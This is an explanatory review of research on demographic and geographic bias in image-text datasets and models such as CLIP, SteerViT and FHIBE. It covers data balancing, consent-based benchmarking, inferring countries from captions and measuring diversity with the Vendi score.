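To test whether the data causes a bias, researchers change the data and retrain the model. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *CLIP the Bias*, training more than 150 versions of CLIP on a billion image-text pairs each. Some versions learned from the original data, and others from data the team had balanced so that women and men were equally common and neither was linked to particular occupations.

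Balancing made the models less likely to choose "man" over "woman" for random pictures and weakened their links between gender and occupations. This is much stronger evidence that training data affects a model's bias than a correlation would be. But neither kind of bias disappeared, and the researchers concluded that balancing alone isn't enough.

The timing of balanced data also affected the two biases differently. The general preference for "man" depended heavily on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. The links with occupations changed gradually with the amount of balanced data, whether it came early or late. A developer could therefore correct the general preference, but not the links with occupations, with a short final phase of training on balanced data.

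The team also tried to remove indirect cues by breaking the link between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the preference for "man" but made the occupational links worse than simple balancing did, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. Balancing tended to improve image classification but harm image search, although better data and a newer design seemed to offset the harm.

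Google DeepMind has since used these filtering techniques in a released model. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that the model is fairer than the previous version, but they also changed the training method and the mix of languages, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

*Data Matters Most* (2025) makes a less controlled comparison between CLIP, trained on OpenAI's private data, and OpenCLIP, trained with the same objective on LAION. Larger CLIP models had less gender skew, but larger OpenCLIP models had more, so the effect of size seems to depend on the data.

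Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, tested SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture matching a written request. They showed it grids of four people and made requests that the pictures gave no basis for answering. On artificial faces, it highlighted a Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 17.2). On real photographs the difference was 2.6 points. The words "criminal" and "thief" never appear in the captions used to train SteerViT's highlighting, so the bias has no obvious source in those captions.

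SteerViT combines an image model and a language model already trained on other data, so the association may have come from that earlier training. Azizi and colleagues did not find the association in the language model alance, and traced it to the layers that connect the two models. Whatever its source, counting crime words in the training captions would not have predicted it. For gender, counting would have predicted a bias toward men but not its strength. "Person" and similar words refer to a man 63.0% of the time in the captions, but in grids of two women and two men, "the person" led SteerViT to a man 84.6% of the time.

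### Asking the people themselves

Machine labels record how a model classifies a person's appearance. For the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), Sony AI instead had people submit photographs of themselves and describe their own pronouns, ancestry and age. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents the dataset, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

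Everyone pictured signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time without returning the payment. The team promises to replace withdrawn images with similar ones where possible. It used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates. It asked people for their pronouns instead of their gender identity, which they may be less willing to make public. Professional annotators added only what is visible in the image, such as body outlines and head direction.

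FHIBE's geography is almost the reverse of COCO's:

| Region | FHIBE | COCO (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| North America | 6.0% | 48.3% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.1% |

It still leaves out most of the world's poorest people. Only 0.3% of the images come from low-income countries, and contributors had to pass a short English test and own a suitable camera or phone.

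The team used FHIBE to test existing models. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of the people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if it treated men as the default. It often got the gender wrong when someone's hairstyle was unusual for their pronouns, such as long hair on a man. CLIP also identified indoor scenes more accurately when the team blacked out the person, especially for people of African ancestry, so it seems to associate their presence with the outdoors. When the team asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, what crime a person had committed, it gave abusive answers more often for men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry.

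Detailed labels can also help to explain a gap. Models that detect people did better for those with darker skin on FHIBE, but for those with lighter skin on the dataset FACET. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE was no longer significant in images showing most of the body, so the original gap probably had more to do with hidden arms and legs than with skin.

FHIBE's main drawback is its cost. Sony AI bought 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each (about ten times the cost of GeoDE's pictures of objects), and rejected nearly two thirds of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 staff who worked on the dataset. FHIBE is therefore far too small to train a large model and serves as a test set.

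Consent is also hard to verify remotely. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the contributors weren't the people pictured. They then investigated 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. If the rate was similar among the people they didn't investigate, more than 50 similar cases may remain. They suspect that higher pay for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, encouraged some contributors to lie about who they were.

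FHIBE's photographs also vary less than those from the web, and the people in them are usually close to the camera and near the centre. Good results on FHIBE may therefore not carry over to photographs of a crowded street. But FHIBE could help researchers check the machine labels for LAION. For example, running the gender classifier on FHIBE's photographs would show how often it labels men with long hair as women.

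## 2026: reading countries from captions

A model can label the people in a web-scale dataset by their appearance, but a photograph of a kitchen or a car often gives no clue to the country where it was taken. REVISE used coordinates, and GeoDE and Dollar Street used photographers whose locations were known. Web-scale datasets rarely include either, so Basu and colleagues inferred countries from place names in captions.

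### Other clues to location

The team considered other ways to locate images, but web image files often lack reliable location data, and a site's web address may not match the place shown. A British travel site, for example, may show beaches in Kenya.

Some models guess a location from the image itself, and they work best on street views. On LAION images whose captions mention a place, GeoCLIP, a specialised model, had a precision of 0.66 (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 0.64 (the share of the right answers it found). In another test, it named the right country for 60% of images of hills but only 19% of those of toilets and 10% of those of jewellery.

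When Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, was also given the caption, its precision rose from 0.77 to 0.97 and its recall from 0.61 to 0.85. The comparison favours captions, because the correct answers came from them.

### From a caption to a country

Place names are often ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both Britain and the United States. Basu's team used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to resolve such cases in three steps. Take the caption "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary":

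1. Gemini extracts the place name, "Calgary".
2. Software finds the ten most similar names in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a database of places and their countries).
3. Gemini reads the caption again, together with these ten entries, and answers "Canada".

If a caption names no place, or only a vague region such as the Caribbean, Gemini should answer "no".

The team tested this on 5,000 LAION captions that it had labelled by hand. It also made about 57,000 test captions by inserting GeoNames places into real captions, and collected 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana and Tajikistan. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

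| Method | LAION captions | Inserted places | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words against GeoNames | 0.90, 0.28 | 0.24, 0.80 | 0.13, 0.81 |
| Software that tags names in text | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.49, 0.21 |
| Geoparsepy (an older location tool) | 0.80, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.65 |
| Gemini alone | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.83 | 0.95, 0.91 |
| Gemini with GeoNames | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.91 |

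Word matching finds most places in the last two tests but also mistakes many ordinary words for places. On the LAION captions, it misses more places but makes fewer of these mistakes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Most of the improvement over older tools comes from the language model, not the gazetteer. GeoNames helped most with the inserted places, but the correct answers for that test also came from GeoNames. On the LAION captions, GPT-4 without a gazetteer scored 0.93 on both measures, slightly better than the full method.

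A precision of 0.91 means that about one answer in eleven is wrong. These errors can distort a small country's share, though they hardly affect a large one's. Suppose 40% of the located captions are American, and Gemini assigns 1 in 100 of these to the country of Georgia because they mention the state. This would add 0.4 percentage points to Georgia's share, which may be more than its true share.

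### Removing irrelevant images

An image whose caption mentions a house may show the people inside rather than the house itself. To remove such images, the team asked three paid workers whether each of roughly 600 images per subject showed that subject. It then trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings of these images. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP without this training.

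Because CLIP is worse at recognising objects from Africa, the filter could discard too many African images. The team reduced this risk by choosing training images from many regions and income groups. The classifier also did about as well on images from five countries it hadn't trained on, but none of them (China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and Spain) is in Africa, so the test doesn't rule out the problem for African images.

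### Which countries appear

Basu and colleagues applied the method to Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions (CC12M), three datasets with English captions. They chose 20 everyday subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses, and took up to a million image-caption pairs per subject from each dataset.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the pairs with a known country, while African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of the pairs with a known country, and 12 of those 15 are also among the top 15 in each of the other two datasets. Combining the datasets would therefore do little to correct the skew.

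The number of images a country has correlates strongly with its GDP, at 0.82 across the datasets. In Re-LAION, the correlation is 0.84 for GDP but only 0.26 for population. The paper uses the symbol ρ, which usually means rank correlation, but doesn't specify which type these figures are. If they are Pearson correlations, the United States could account for much of the result, because it has both the largest economy and a very large number of images.

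Houses are an exception, with a correlation of only 0.28. In Re-LAION, 60.8% of the located house images are from Europe and 22.0% are from North America. Advertisements for British homes may be part of the reason. One of the paper's sample captions advertises a "4 bed detached house for sale" in Rochester.

Simply counting country names gives a very different ranking. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* searched captions for each country's name and adjective, such as "France" and "French". China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France and the United States, while the United Kingdom was eleventh. The datasets and subjects differ, but the method probably affects the ranking too. A caption about Ohio or Leeds often doesn't name the country, whereas "French" may describe a style of door and "china" may mean porcelain.

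### Captions in other languages

Basu's team also translated Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from Re-LAION into English and applied the same method. The table shows each continent's share of the located captions, averaged over the subjects:

| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 47.4% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
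| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Captions in a given language mostly mention places where people speak it. A developer who keeps only English captions therefore loses many of the web's South American images. Adding Spanish captions would help restore them, but none of the four languages studied raises Africa's share noticeably. Arabic, French, Portuguese or Swahili captions might, but the study didn't include them.

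The Hindi figures are the least certain because only five of the 20 subjects had enough captions. Translation errors could also affect all four languages, especially if the software mistranslates the names of small towns.

### Captions that name no place

The method can't locate 55.1% of the Re-LAION captions because they don't name a place. The problem is much worse for some subjects than others:

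| Subject | Re-LAION captions without a location |
|---|---|
| Island | 12.8% |
| Hotel | 16.8% |
| House | 37.1% |
| Car | 66.8% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% |
| Toilet | 87.9% |

The country shares describe only the captions that could be matched to a country. For kitchens, 83% of captions could not be matched, so African countries' 1.7% share of the matched captions is about 0.3% of all kitchen captions.

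This method mismeasures countries' shares of a dataset if captions name places more often for some countries than for others. People may be more likely to mention a place when it is unusual for their readers, just as captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Suppose a dataset has 900 American kitchens and 100 Moroccan ones, and the captions name the place for 10% of the American kitchens and 50% of the Moroccan ones. The method would locate 90 American and 50 Moroccan kitchens, so Morocco's share would appear to be 36% instead of 10%, and the skew towards the United States would be underestimated. The method could also overestimate that skew, since American property advertisements usually include an address.

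The place a caption mentions also may not be where someone took the picture. The team's examples of captions with a location include "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag", but that photograph could come from a factory in any country. The method measures which countries a dataset's captions refer to. That isn't the same as where its images come from, but it may matter more for what a model learns about "America".

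Basu and colleagues recommend that dataset builders record where images come from. Those records would also let researchers test models that locate images without captions.

### Comparison with real-world counts

REVISE's tag ratios leave users to check for themselves whether a skew reflects the real world. Basu's team made that check for eight subjects, using outside statistics such as the number of households in each country for houses and the length of the coastline for beaches. The comparison is

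ratio = country's share of the dataset's images of a thing ÷ country's share of that thing in the world

The team called a country over-represented if the ratio was at least 1.5, and under-represented if it was below 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5). A country with 2% of the world's houses is over-represented if it has at least 3% of the house images, and under-represented if it has less than 1.33%. An earlier study of language models used a cut-off of 3 to find only extreme cases. With that cut-off, the limits for the same country would be 6% and 0.67%.

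| Subject | Real-world measure | Countries under-represented | Countries over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Hotel | Tourism statistics | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Road | Size of road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
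| Jewellery | Jewellery exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |
| Average | | 33.8% | 32.4% |

These figures are for Re-LAION, and those for DataComp are similar. The United States is consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often under-represented.

Some of the real-world measures are poor substitutes for a count. Average elevation doesn't depend on a country's size, so by this standard Bhutan should have more mountain pictures than the United States. Exports reflect where companies make and sell jewellery, not where people wear it. A few countries dominate that trade, so most others have a tiny expected share and can easily exceed it. The results for houses and roads are more informative.

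The percentages also count every country equally, and one over-represented country can lower the ratios of all the rest. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's houses but 46% of the house images. The other countries have 90% of the houses and 54% of the images, so their average ratio is 0.6. All of them could count as under-represented even if their images were divided among them in proportion to their houses.

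Random variation can also put small countries outside the limits. If a country should have ten images, this would happen about one time in five. A margin of error for each country would show which results are reliable.

### More images and more variety

A country could have thousands of images that all look alike, so Basu's team measured variety with the Vendi score. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced it as an estimate of how many completely different items a collection is equivalent to. For a collection of n items, the score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they are all completely different.

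The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of images, from 0 to 1. After dividing the table by n, one computes its eigenvalues, which describe how the collection's content is spread over independent patterns. They always add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ × log λ)

where λ stands for each eigenvalue and log is the natural logarithm. The sum is an entropy, like the one REVISE uses to measure the variety of scenes.

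With two images of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2:

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 (completely different) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

Two rather similar images therefore count as 1.38 different ones. A collection of 90 identical blue diamonds and 10 identical yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, would also score 1.38. The score depends on both the number of kinds and how evenly they are mixed.

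Basu and colleagues calculated the score from CLIP embeddings for every country with more than 100 images of a subject. In Re-LAION, kitchens and bedrooms had the lowest average score (4.6 each) and shops the highest (about 16). Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the average rank correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.67 in DataComp.

Norway has 715 images of roads in Re-LAION and a score of 8.82, while Mexico has 274 and 13.98. The Norwegian images mostly show roads through mountains and other scenery. The Mexican ones also show people and cars, and their captions often mention the police and migrants. Mexico's higher score may therefore reflect news photography more than a greater variety of roads.

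Small samples tend to lower the score, so the difference in the number of images doesn't explain Mexico's higher score. This tendency could explain some of the correlation between quantity and variety, though. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that samples below 10,000 are adequate for some similarity measures but not for others. Comparing equal numbers of images from each country would avoid the problem.

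The Vendi score can't show what kind of variety a collection has. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections of text. The Vendi score was among the better ones, but none of the measures isolated the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. Results also changed with the embedding model.

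The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, barely registers some differences between images. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to answer specific questions about generated images of 16 countries, such as how well maintained a house looked. The Vendi score had a correlation of 0.56 with variety in the main object's appearance, but 0.06 with variety in its state of repair. A country whose houses all look run-down could therefore still get a high score.

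Mistakes in generated images can also raise the score. When Basu's team used Stable Diffusion to generate images of kitchens, those for Morocco scored 2.52 and those for the United States 1.67, although the training sample had 144 Moroccan kitchens and 30,818 American ones. Some of the images for Morocco didn't show kitchens, which made the set look more varied.

### Differences within India

A dataset can include many images from a country but take most of them from a few regions. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with equal numbers of faces from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They started with freely licensed portraits on Wikimedia Commons, using database records of where people were born, lived, worked or studied.

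The number of portraits found varied widely between Indian states. Maharashtra, which includes Mumbai, had 2,362, while Sikkim, in the north-east, had only two. Maharashtra has roughly 180 times as many people as Sikkim, but nearly 1,200 times as many portraits. Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, had 467. A count by country would hide these differences by grouping all the portraits under "India".

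The team then tested CLIP and similar models by searching for "an Indian person" in a balanced set of faces. Five of the 36 regions (Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat) supplied about 45% to 50% of the top 500 results for most models, compared with the 14% they would supply under equal treatment. North-eastern states such as Nagaland and Mizoram each supplied less than 0.5%. Maharashtra wasn't among the top five, so the number of portraits on Wikimedia doesn't predict which faces the models associate with India.

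The test set has weaknesses. Where Wikimedia had too few portraits, the team added results from image searches such as "Sikkim man face", which may favour stereotypical faces. If there still weren't enough, it added altered copies of existing pictures. For one union territory, it had only 13 of the 100 pictures of women it needed. But the source of the pictures doesn't fully explain the results, because the models still favoured Puducherry's pictures, most of which also came from image searches.

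The skew could affect decisions about people. When Mohsin's team used one version of CLIP to label faces as either "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate", it labelled 87% of the faces from Assam as Indian, but only 22% of those from neighbouring Arunachal Pradesh. After the team adjusted the model to remove differences between states, both figures rose to 100%, but the test included no foreign faces, so a model that labelled every face as Indian would also have scored 100%.
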